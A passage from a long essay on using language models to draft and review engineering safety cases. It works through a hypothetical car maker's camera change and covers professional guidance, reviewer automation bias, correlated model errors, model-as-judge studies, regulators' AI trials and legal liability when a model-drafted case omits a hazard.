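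Under the NSPE's own definition, an engineer who only reviews a document after someone else has prepared it is not in responsible charge. Yet the ethics board accepted that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, largely because of the thorough review. The board compared using AI to supervising an engineering intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints at the start and then challenges the intern's recommendations. On this view, a design needs the engineer's direction from the start as well as a careful check at the end.

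State licensing boards also have a common position. Their national council, NCEES, adopted a statement in 2025, which licensees in one state received with the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Idaho noted that the statement was not part of its law or rules. The American positions differ from one another, and from ONR's, mainly on disclosure and on how closely the engineer must take part:

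| Guidance | What the engineer or company must do | Disclosure and records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-02 | Take part from conception to completion, and check AI work at least as hard as a person's | No general duty to tell the client, but worth considering if AI played a significant role | Ethics opinion |
| NCEES statement | Oversee all critical processes and check outputs independently | Document methods, data sources and assumptions | Position statement for state boards |
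| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Keep direct control and be able to reproduce the output without AI | Keep detailed records of inputs and outputs | Guidelines on existing binding rules |
| ONR | Oversee the use of AI well enough to be sure that the output is fit for purpose | Be open in the safety case about where and how AI contributed | Advice to inspectors |

The NSPE's position on disclosure isn't entirely consistent. In its discussion, it says Engineer A should have credited AI's large contribution, but it concludes that Engineer A did not have to tell the client unless the contract required it. An engineer who follows ONR's stricter expectation will satisfy both.

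The professional rules in other countries are looser or more general. In Canada, *Engineering Dimensions*, the magazine of the regulator Professional Engineers Ontario, advised licence holders in autumn 2025 to balance progress with responsibility. The magazine doesn't necessarily reflect the regulator's policy, so its advice is much weaker than North Carolina's guidelines. In the UK, most engineers don't need a licence, and chartered status, which the Engineering Council oversees, is usually voluntary. The stricter demands on a British signatory tend to come from the industry's regulator, such as ONR, or from the employer.

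In Australia, the rules vary by state, and Queensland's are among the stricter. Its Professional Engineers Act 2002 generally requires a registered engineer to do professional engineering work or supervise it directly, which means directing the work as well as evaluating it. This requirement is close to the American idea of responsible charge.

Under the American standard, Tarrant isn't in responsible charge of the camera case, because he reads it only when it is nearly finished. Pettifer is in responsible charge if she decided what the model should do, gave it the right sources and made the engineering decisions herself. An American company that asked someone like Tarrant to seal the document might therefore be asking the wrong person. Ardley needs Pettifer's signature to certify that she directed the work, and Tarrant's to certify that the company can rely on it.

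American licensing boards are still working out how to judge work like this. A contributor to NCEES's magazine, *Licensure Exchange* (June 2026), describes the recurring question of how boards can evaluate AI-assisted work without lowering the standard of public safety.

### What authors and approvers need to know

According to NCEES, using AI doesn't qualify an engineer to work in an unfamiliar field, though companies may hope it will. The NSPE's ethics board applied the same rule in 1998 to a CD-ROM whose advertisement told engineers that they could design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed one. The board decided that an engineer with no relevant experience couldn't ethically offer design services by relying on the disc. So Pettifer needs to understand cameras and braking before she asks a model about them.

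She and Tarrant also need to know how models fail, but not how to build one. A model may omit a hazard, cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, drop the conditions from a test result or confuse a safety limit with an operating range. An engineer who expects only obvious nonsense will miss these. Tarrant also has to recognise the failures Pettifer is likely to have missed, which are mostly omissions.

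ONR repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that a safety case needs someone skilled at developing it and someone skilled at challenging it, and that the second skill is too often missing. Ardley could test for that skill by giving each approver a ten-page draft containing one planted example of each common failure, full access to the evidence, and a few hours to examine the draft. An approver who finds the false citation but not the missing hazard needs practice at listing the hazards before reading. Ardley should rewrite the test when it adopts a new model, because the typical failures may change.

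But a single test can't establish good judgement. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, suggests that a licensing system designed today might put less weight on exams and more on portfolios of work, verified project experience, peer assessment and evidence of decisions made in complex conditions. An approver's portfolio could include cases he refused or restricted, his reasons, and what happened afterwards.

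### Engineers who never write a draft

Tarrant learned to judge safety cases partly by writing them. If models write the drafts from now on, the engineers who replace him in 15 years may never have written one. They might then recognise a well-written argument without being able to tell whether it is sound.

Engineer A had good technical knowledge but had depended on a mentor's reviews, and turned to AI when the mentor retired. The NSPE's ethics board said that AI can't replicate critical discussion, mentorship or professional development. A junior who gets a finished draft from a model in ten minutes may also have less reason to ask a senior colleague for help, and both may miss out on the discussion.

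One reply is that companies can separate training from production. Junior engineers could write practice cases by hand while the model drafts the real ones, just as pilots practise emergencies in simulators. This might be better than the old system, in which juniors learned from whatever work came in and spent much of their time on formatting.

Separate training would use up some of the time the model saves Ardley. If two juniors each spend 20 hours writing a practice section and a senior engineer spends eight hours discussing both, the training takes 48 of the 68 hours saved in the example above. The company would still save 20 hours, but managers under pressure could easily cut the training first, because cutting it wouldn't weaken the next case and the harm would appear years later.

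Practice cases also lack real outcomes. If Siddique is right that engineers develop judgement by comparing their predictions with what happened, an invented system with a sample answer won't teach them much. Ardley could ask juniors to predict how far the new camera will see at dusk before the test team measures it, or to write a hazard analysis for an old car and then read its warranty claims. Juniors could also write one real section of each case by hand, which would save the model and Pettifer some of the work and so offset part of the time spent.

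The reply is therefore sound in principle, but only for companies that reserve time for juniors to write arguments. A company that doesn't know how many hours its juniors spent doing this last year probably doesn't have a separate training system.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All this assumes that a competent person with enough time can oversee a model's work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green disputes that assumption for a different kind of tool, the algorithms that governments use to make or inform decisions about people. Green examined 41 policies on these algorithms and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies call for. Green also argued that requiring it anyway makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the supplier blame whoever was supposed to be watching.

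Safety cases are easier to review than many of those decisions, partly because people can check whether a reference supports a claim. An official who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend can't look up the right answer, but Tarrant can open the test report. He also has a week, if Ardley gives it to him, and can send the draft back as often as he likes.

Green's argument is much stronger for omissions. Nothing on the page shows that a hazard is missing, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think Tarrant will notice. If Ardley lets a model write the hazard list and cites Tarrant's review as the justification, it does what Green describes. The review makes the tool seem safe to use, and Tarrant gets the blame for a failure he was unlikely to catch.

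Oversight fails as a safeguard both when people review other people's work and when they review a model's. Banning the model wouldn't solve the problem, since people failed to oversee other people's work on the Nimrod. But a model can produce far more text for the same reviewer to read.

Another defence is that someone has to be accountable, and a model can't be. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, hold that accountability must rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. An approver who can stop the launch but hasn't understood the case meets only the first of these conditions. Naming him as responsible doesn't help him understand the case, so this defence works only if the company also gives him the time and access to do so.

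Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. A car maker's safety case wouldn't normally go through a public vote, but Ardley can meet the demand for evidence by testing Tarrant with planted errors under his normal deadline, as it might test its other reviewers. If he found four of five wrong entries but only one of five missing hazards, Ardley would have some reason to count his review as a safeguard against false claims, but almost none to count it as one against omissions.

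## Assessing a case that AI helped to write

If the approver can't reliably notice missing hazards, Ardley needs someone else to look for them. Ines Rowe, the independent assessor, reports her findings to Owen Tarrant before he signs, but as an outsider she knows only what Ardley shows her.

Rowe could not tell from Ardley's table of 31 hazards whether Joan Pettifer and a colleague had worked out most of the hazards, or a model had written every row and Pettifer had tidied the wording in an afternoon.

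Two identical tables are equally complete, but their history still matters because Rowe can't see how complete either one is. She has to infer that from the search behind each table, just as "no cracks found" means little until the reader knows how the inspector looked for them.

### Siddique's questions at Ardley

Siddique suggests that assessors ask which arrangement of people and AI produced each analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where the claims came from.

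According to Ardley's provenance record, Pettifer and her colleague Okoro each listed hazards before they saw the model's list. Rowe can ask for the original files and check that nobody opened the model's list before 12 November, when Pettifer combined the three lists. She should also compare the two engineers' lists. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) for the same system. If Pettifer's and Okoro's lists have the same headings in the same order, they may have started from the same draft.

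Rowe should then interview the two engineers separately. She could ask what they disagreed about, or which hazard they spent an hour on and then dropped. They will probably remember an argument or a dead end if they searched for the hazards themselves, but perhaps only the wording if they edited a draft.

**The AI's ability.** If a model drafted an analysis and people reviewed it, Siddique wants evidence that the model does well enough on comparable tasks, or an explicit justification for using it without that evidence. At Ardley, this applies mainly to the model-drafted list of which parts of the old case the new camera affects. Rowe should ask how the same version of the model did on an earlier change whose effects Ardley now knows, because a supplier's general benchmark score wouldn't show how well it does this task.

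The hazard record also provides a rough test of the model's ability. Working alone, the model found 14 of the engineers' 25 hazards, or 56%. The engineers found 14 of the model's 19, or 74%. If Ardley wanted the model to draft the hazard table for its next camera, the reviewers would have to find about 40% of the hazards the model missed to match these two engineers ((0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56)). The counts are small, but they are a reason for Rowe to object if Ardley proposes this without testing its reviewers.

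Siddique says that if a model identified most of the hazards and people only edited them, the quality of the analysis depends on the model's ability rather than the engineers'. According to Ardley's record, the model alone identified six of the 31 hazards. Rowe should trace those six to the design documents and ask Pettifer how each could happen.

Rowe should also read the model's rejected suggestions. Pettifer dismissed seven because they repeated listed hazards in other words. But "the image arrives late" and "the image freezes" can look like repeats even though they need different controls, and an author in a hurry could merge them and lose a hazard.

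### A fresh search on one part

All these checks depend partly on an honest record and honest answers. Rowe can get more direct evidence by searching for hazards herself. She might pick one part to search, such as everything that could happen to the camera in a garage, since the model never had the repair manual. She doesn't tell Ardley which part she picked. She and a colleague list the hazards from the design documents before they open Ardley's table, then check whether each one is in the table.

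If the table contains only 80% of the hazards in that part, the chance that it includes all n hazards on Rowe's list is 0.8^n, which is 17% for eight hazards and 4.4% for 14. So if Rowe finds 14 hazards and the table has them all, she can be about 95% confident that it contains at least 80% of the hazards in that part. The calculation assumes that she is as likely to think of a hazard missing from the table as of one in it. An obscure hazard could escape both her and Pettifer, so 95% is probably too high.

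If Rowe finds a hazard that isn't in the table, she should report it and leave Pettifer to add it. She should also ask why Ardley's search missed it, because the same weakness may affect other parts.

### Models as reviewers

Rowe may want a model's help with a long case. *LLMs as Judges* tested this in 2025 on four assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. The four included cases for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, part of Baidu's self-driving software, and a messaging server.

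Four models reviewed each case: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used four criteria from the GSN standard:

- whether a reader can follow the links from the claims to the evidence
- whether the structure is sound, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims
- whether the case is complete and unambiguous enough to understand
- whether the argument is convincing when somebody challenges it

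With three kinds of instructions and five runs of each combination, the models produced 960 reviews.

The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. If one of these models had given Ardley's case a 2, that would not have helped Rowe predict another model's score.

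One of the researchers then rated the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, with 1 again the best score. With plain instructions, the four models averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95, when it had step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. Those reviews scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness, but about 3 for usefulness on every criterion except structure, where they scored 1.9. A detailed review can therefore still be of limited help to the person who has to fix the case.

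The models found real problems. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that there was no evidence in the case for the pump to support the claim that the risk of overdose had been mitigated. However, all four models missed some unsupported claims and sometimes made things up. Gemini reported that another claim about the pump had no support when it did, apparently because two claims had the same label. The models also criticised references to outside documents that they hadn't received.

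Ordinary software can list every claim in a GSN diagram with nothing beneath it, so Rowe doesn't need a language model to find unsupported claims. A language model would be more useful for finding inconsistencies in meaning, which Rowe can then confirm herself.

The study concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews, because the models miss problems, invent others and sometimes give generic advice. It also warned about automation bias and the effort of filtering the reviews. The study had no answer key, so it can't show what share of the faults the models missed. All four models date from May 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models.

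### Judgement without an answer key

Newer models have also struggled with a different kind of expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

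The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may not have been much better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

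Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. They found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

These results apply only partly to safety cases. TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, whereas many questions in an assessment have a right answer, such as whether a test report covers the new camera. Models also do much better with written criteria. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether AI agents had done anything unsafe, using a separate set of criteria for each task. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts, though the reviewers had seen its verdicts, which may have raised the figure.

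*TASTE* is more relevant when Rowe has to decide whether a residual doubt is acceptable, or whether five fog tests are enough. No document answers these questions, and Rowe shouldn't give much weight to a model's confident opinion. But a reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so a model with all of Ardley's evidence might do better.

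The human part of the experiment may be more useful to Rowe than the models' scores. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On judgements they were strongly confident about, agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after the discussion. Some of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. A second assessor who reads the argument separately and then discusses it with Rowe could catch the same kind of mistake.

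### When the author and the assessor use similar models

Rowe is independent of Ardley, but if her firm also uses Calder 4, the model that helped to write the case, the same model may miss the same fault twice. Using a different company's model reduces this problem less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

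Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. If Rowe's model would make the same mistake as Ardley's about how cameras behave in fog, it may approve that mistake.

Multiple-choice questions are very different from hazard analysis, but other tasks show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

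A test in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) included much newer models. People had identified ten harmful responses that an AI safety judge had confidently missed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the harmful responses that the system would have passed to a second judge, catching eight of nine. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a second model helps least when the first is confidently wrong, which is when an assessor most needs help.

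A small calculation shows what correlation does to a second check. Suppose the author's model misses a share m₁ of the faults in a case and the assessor's model misses a share m₂. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

If each model misses 20 faults in 100, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss, out of 100 | Share of the author's misses that the assessor catches |
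|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 16% |

If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.8, four times as many faults get past both models as when the misses are independent. Nobody has measured this correlation for safety cases, and the 0.77 correlation for forecasts describes a different kind of error, so the table can't be used to predict what Rowe would miss.

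The formula also shows that a less thorough second reviewer can be more useful if their misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose that Ardley's model misses 20% of the faults and Rowe can add either a second model or an engineer. The second model misses only 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with those of Ardley's model. The engineer misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1. Ardley's model and the second model together miss 9.2% of the faults, while Ardley's model and the engineer together miss 7.8%.

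An engineer who has already read the model's list may lose this advantage. If Siddique is right that a draft narrows people's search, reading it first makes a person more likely to miss what the model missed. Rowe should therefore finish her own search before she reads Ardley's table or runs a model on it.

Rowe should also tell Ardley which model she uses, and Ardley should tell her the same. They could then test the two models together by planting 50 faults in an old case. If Ardley's model misses ten, the useful figure is how many of those ten Rowe's model catches. Her model's total score is less useful because it could catch the other 40 faults and still miss all ten.

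### How regulators use models

Regulators have begun to use language models too. In *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, ONR's innovation lead, Paolo Picca, told Hall about several internal trials in late 2025. One explored whether models could help inspectors find key information in safety case documents more quickly. Others used models to simplify ONR's guidance and to preserve the knowledge of inspectors who may soon retire. Picca said inspectors would keep their role in assessments and regulatory decisions. ONR doesn't seem to have published results from the safety case trial.

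The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, launched an internal assistant called SimplifAI in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using NRC documents rather than the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC intends it to make staff more productive, not to replace its experts. In March 2026 most of the agency's uses of AI were still pilots, and it was testing models from OpenAI and Google on public data.

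By September the NRC was a few months from publishing a new AI strategy. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she would measure success by whether inspectors spent less time on administration and technical reviewers found information faster, not by the number of new tools. The NRC is exploring uses of AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. It wants staff to know when AI is appropriate, how to check and challenge its output, and "when human judgment must prevail".

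Carusone also said that when a company uses AI, the NRC needs to know what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. An assessor like Rowe could ask Ardley the same questions.

Both regulators' plans leave the final decision with people. The smaller decisions that lead up to it are harder to classify. Even a search for information, which seems clerical, can affect the assessment, because an inspector reads only a sample of a safety case and a search tool can influence which pages are in it. Suppose an inspector asks where the case justifies the time an operator needs to close a valve, and the tool finds nothing. The case may contain no justification, or the tool may have missed it because the page refers to "isolation" instead of "closing". An inspector who accepts the result without checking has left part of the assessment to the tool.

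Inspectors themselves should decide what to sample, whether the dutyholder's answers are good enough, which doubts to pursue, and whether to permit the activity. They should also read some pages that the AI tool didn't suggest. If the dutyholder, the assessor and the regulator all use models with similar blind spots, those pages may be the only ones that somebody chose without a model's help.

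## Who is liable when the case is wrong

Suppose every check at Ardley Motors fails. The language model, Calder 4, drafted the list of items in the old safety case that the new camera affects, but left out the radar. It also advised Joan Pettifer, the author, that the old radar tests were still valid, so she didn't repeat them. Owen Tarrant, the approver, traced the claims about the camera and signed. Ines Rowe, the independent assessor, did her own search for what could happen in a garage and never looked at the radar.

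The new camera's bracket is wider than the old bracket and blocks part of the radar's view towards the kerb. In October 2027 a pedestrian, Daniel Marsh, steps into the road in Leeds. The radar detects him late, the driver doesn't react in time, and the car hits him at 40 km/h. He survives with a serious spinal injury. A week later, a technician finds the cause by holding the two brackets side by side.

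Marsh wants compensation, and the authorities want to know whether anyone committed an offence. No court appears to have decided either question for a safety case, or any other engineering document, that AI helped to write. The closest thing to guidance in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a July 2026 legal statement that barristers drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. It doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

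### Claims against Ardley

Marsh's easiest claim is against Ardley, the dutyholder, and he can make it without mentioning AI. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the producer was. Marsh has to prove that the car was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, that he suffered an injury, and that the defect caused it. Ardley would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but repeating the old radar tests would have revealed it.

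Even this claim could be slow. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a review of the 1987 Act, reports that claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical cases.

Marsh could also sue for negligence. Ardley is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but as Whittaker explains, nobody can be vicariously liable for what a model like Calder 4 does, because a model isn't a legal person. Marsh would have to find a person at fault, perhaps Pettifer or the manager who decided how engineers should use the model.

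Liability for breaching some duties doesn't depend on finding that person, because the law doesn't let whoever holds the duty pass it on. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to claim a contribution from the developer. An employer also can't pass on its duty to provide a safe system of work, so an injured Ardley test driver might have an easier negligence claim than Marsh.

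Criminal law is similar. Sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 require employers to protect their staff and the public from the risks of their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40, the employer has to prove that it could not practicably have done more. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a contractor's worker was burned while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction because the repair was part of the owner's undertaking. A court would presumably treat safety work that an employer gave to an AI model the same way. Prosecutors might prefer product safety law for a car already on the road, but the 1974 Act would be central after an accident at a factory or test track.

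The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes the licence holder of a British nuclear site liable for injuries from a nuclear accident there, without proof of fault, and generally shields everyone else from those claims. Victims would not need to know which person or AI system wrote the safety case.

### Wrong information given to a regulator

A company can also break the law by submitting an inaccurate or incomplete document, before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, section 50.9 of the nuclear regulations, requires information that a licensee or applicant gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule makes no exception for honest mistakes or for text that a model drafted. If a model invented a test report and nobody noticed, the application would still be inaccurate.

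In 1978 a federal appeals court agreed with the NRC that an omission could be a "material false statement", and that a company could be liable without knowing that what it said was false. The Virginia power company in the case had failed to tell the regulator about a geological fault at its North Anna site. The case concerned an older provision, but it should worry anyone who plans to submit a hazard list from a model, because the list could omit hazards they don't know about.

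The second half of section 50.9 is narrower. A company that identifies information with significant implications for public safety must notify the NRC within two working days, but FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information* shows that the company breaks this part only if it has already identified the information as significant. If nobody reads a model's archived list of doubts, the company may not have identified anything. That gives the company a reason not to read the list, but a poor one, and an unread warning would still badly damage its defense against a negligence claim.

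Britain has created stricter offences for self-driving vehicles. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for such vehicles, or seeking to be, commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety, or fails to provide required safety information. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, and to avoid conviction the company must prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". An individual can go to prison for up to five years.

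The maximum sentence rises to 14 years under section 25 if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The prosecution must then show that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind caused the death or injury while the vehicle was driving itself.

Marsh's accident falls outside these sections because Ardley's car only helps a human driver. But suppose Ardley reuses the safety case when it applies to sell a self-driving version. The statement in the case that "the new camera does not affect the radar" would be false and obviously relevant to safety. If the case instead never mentioned the radar, the prosecution would have to argue that a document presented as complete was misleading, and that argument is less certain to succeed.

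The offences were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. In October 2026, techUK still expected a further consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

### The author, the approver and the standard of care

Marsh is unlikely to sue Pettifer or Tarrant personally, since Ardley has the money and is liable for both of them. Their conduct may still determine whether Ardley was negligent.

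To decide whether a professional was negligent, an English court asks whether a responsible body of the same profession would have acted as the defendant did. This test, known as *Bolam* after a 1957 case, still applies to professionals who use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce thinks professionals are likely to fall below the standard if, for example, they don't check that a system suits the task or don't oversee its output. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* adds failing to explain to clients how a professional is using AI.

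Pettifer's decision to have a model search the old case is probably defensible, because people miss things in hundreds of pages. Dropping the radar tests on the model's advice is much harder to defend if she never opened the drawing that shows the bracket and the radar together. Marsh would call safety engineers to testify that no competent colleague would have done that. Against Tarrant, he would have to show that a competent approver would have asked why a change at the front of the car had produced no new radar tests. Tarrant's defence would be stronger if he had notes from a week's review than if the file log showed that he spent one afternoon on the case.

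Declining to use AI could also be negligent. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available AI system could have detected. Suppose Ardley had banned models, and Pettifer, searching by hand, had overlooked the effect of the camera's delay on the stopping distance. An injured person who sued could point to trials in which models found over 90% of the requirements that a change affected. The claim would probably fail in 2026, because those trials weren't on safety cases and safety engineers have no settled practice that Pettifer could have departed from. In a few years it might succeed. A company that decides against using a model for a task should therefore write down why, just as it would if it decided to use one.

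Both employees also have a duty under criminal law, set by section 7 of the 1974 Act, to take reasonable care for the safety of people whom their work may affect. Under section 37, a director or manager is also guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Whether Tarrant is senior enough for section 37 to apply would depend on how much real authority he has.

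### The assessor

Rowe's firm has a contract with Ardley but not with Marsh, so Marsh would first have to show that Rowe owed him a duty of care. The nearest precedent is *Perrett v Collins* (1998), in which the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. Rowe could answer that her case is different because the aircraft could not legally have flown without the inspector's certificate, whereas her report only advised Tarrant, who made the decision.

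If she did owe a duty, the dispute would be about her sample. Assessors can't examine everything, and a reasonable one might have picked the garage. Her position would be weaker if she had read in Ardley's record that a model drafted the list of affected parts and hadn't tested that list. Ardley is a more likely claimant than Marsh. If Ardley had paid Marsh, it could seek a contribution from her firm, up to any limit in the contract.

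### The AI supplier

The taskforce distinguishes between developers of general-purpose models and developers of tools built for one job. The developer of a single-purpose tool may owe a duty to the person harmed if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for professionals to detect and would cause harm. A missing hazard is a good example of such an error. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or poorly tested.

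This is bad for Ardley, which built its own drafting tool around Calder 4 and so is the company most like the developer of the radiologist's tool. If Ardley had bought a specialised hazard analysis product instead, it and Marsh would both have had a more promising target for a claim.

The supplier can't easily escape liability by arguing that the model acted unpredictably. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain of causation, even when deliberate. The supplier has a better argument in Pettifer's review. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the manufacturer owed a duty partly because there was no reasonable chance that anyone would inspect the drink before it reached the customer. A supplier that tells its customers to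 check every output will say that it expected an inspection. Marsh's best reply would be that the supplier knew how seldom such inspections find an omission.

### Would a careful reviewer have caught it?

In a negligence claim, Marsh must usually show that he would not have been injured without the carelessness he alleges. A human review makes this difficult because he has to show what would have happened in Ardley's office if people had worked differently. The answer depends on which mistake he alleges. The table uses Siddique's illustrative values and an invented test result in which Tarrant, checked with planted errors, found one in five of the missing hazards.

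| Alleged mistake | What should have happened | Chance of finding the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Ardley let the model search first | An engineer searches first, with enough time | 85% |
| Pettifer reviewed the model's list in too little time | She reviews it with the full time | 14% |
| Tarrant skimmed the case | He reviews it properly | 20% |

A civil claimant must show that their case is more likely than not to be true. On these figures only the first claim succeeds, even if Pettifer and Tarrant were both careless, because a careful review would probably have missed the hazard too. The research on automation bias therefore tends to make it harder to hold a careless reviewer liable and easier to hold liable the manager who relied on review. That seems roughly fair, since the manager chose the arrangement.

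A court, though, would consider this particular bracket rather than averages. Anyone could have seen the bracket on one drawing, and an expert might persuade the court that a careful engineer would certainly have opened that drawing. The averages would be a better guide for a subtler hazard, such as a radar reflection that occurs only in wet snow.

Courts can sometimes find a defendant liable despite a gap in the evidence of causation. Whittaker notes that a judge may ask whether the mistake materially contributed to the harm, even if nobody can show that it was decisive. In *Fairchild* (2002), where science couldn't establish the cause of an illness, the House of Lords accepted proof that the defendants had materially increased the risk. Judges have applied that approach only to personal injury claims, and Marsh's is one.

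The taskforce suggests that a court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information caused the uncertainty, and that experts could run simulations with different inputs. If Ardley kept its instructions and sources, and the supplier still offers the same version of Calder 4, an expert could run the search a hundred times. If 97 runs list the radar, Ardley was unlucky, and Marsh will ask why it ran the search only once. If no run lists it, a test on an earlier change might have revealed the weakness before anyone relied on the model.

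Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. It is an open question whether a pedestrian's injury counts as harm by an AI system under the decree if the AI was used only to draft the safety case.

### The new European rules

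If the accident had happened in Munich, with a car first sold there in 2027, Marsh could rely on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. A car placed on the market earlier stays under the old rules, even if the accident happens later.

The directive defines software as a product and, like the British Act, doesn't require proof of fault. Several of its articles would help Marsh:

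- In judging whether a product is defective, a court must take into account the failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". Automatic braking is an obvious candidate.
- Once Marsh has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order Ardley to disclose relevant evidence. If Ardley fails to do so, the court presumes that the car was defective.
- If he faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that he has shown to be likely. Ardley may try to rebut this.
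- A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce Ardley's liability to him, and no contract can exclude it.

So Ardley couldn't reduce what it owes Marsh by blaming Calder 4's supplier. Marsh's lawyers would probably ask for the safety case and its provenance record among their first documents. Some companies may decide to keep fewer records as a result, and the gaps could lose them the presumption and perhaps the only proof that their engineers searched for hazards properly.

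It is unclear whether the supplier is liable. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the car maker, but a component has to be part of the product or connected to it. The braking software meets that test, but Calder 4 never went into the car. Marsh could argue that Calder 4, as software, is itself a defective product that injured him. He would then have to show that a line missing from a list caused a collision a year later. The supplier would also argue that his complaint is really about information, which isn't a product under the directive, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out. No court has yet had the chance to decide.

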